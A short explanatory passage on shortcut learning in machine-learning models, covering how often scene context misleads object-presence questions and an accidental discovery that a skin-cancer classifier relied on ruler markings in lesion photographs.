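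A model that uses scene context to expect a keyboard near a monitor, for example, will usually be right. Mohammad and Younis examined 492 questions that people had written about whether an object was in a photograph, and only 6.7% asked about an absent object that the scene suggested. Whether a model relies too heavily on context depends on how often context misleads where people will use the model, which planted watermarks don't measure. A watermark on synthetic speech can also be useful evidence where nobody has a reason to add or remove it.

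The remaining shortcuts are those nobody has thought of, and Nauta and colleagues found one by accident. To check that inpainting itself was harmless, they filled random areas of photographs that had no coloured patches, expecting the predictions to change little. In a few cases the predicted probability of cancer dropped sharply because the program had painted over ruler markings, which are more common in photographs of malignant lesions.
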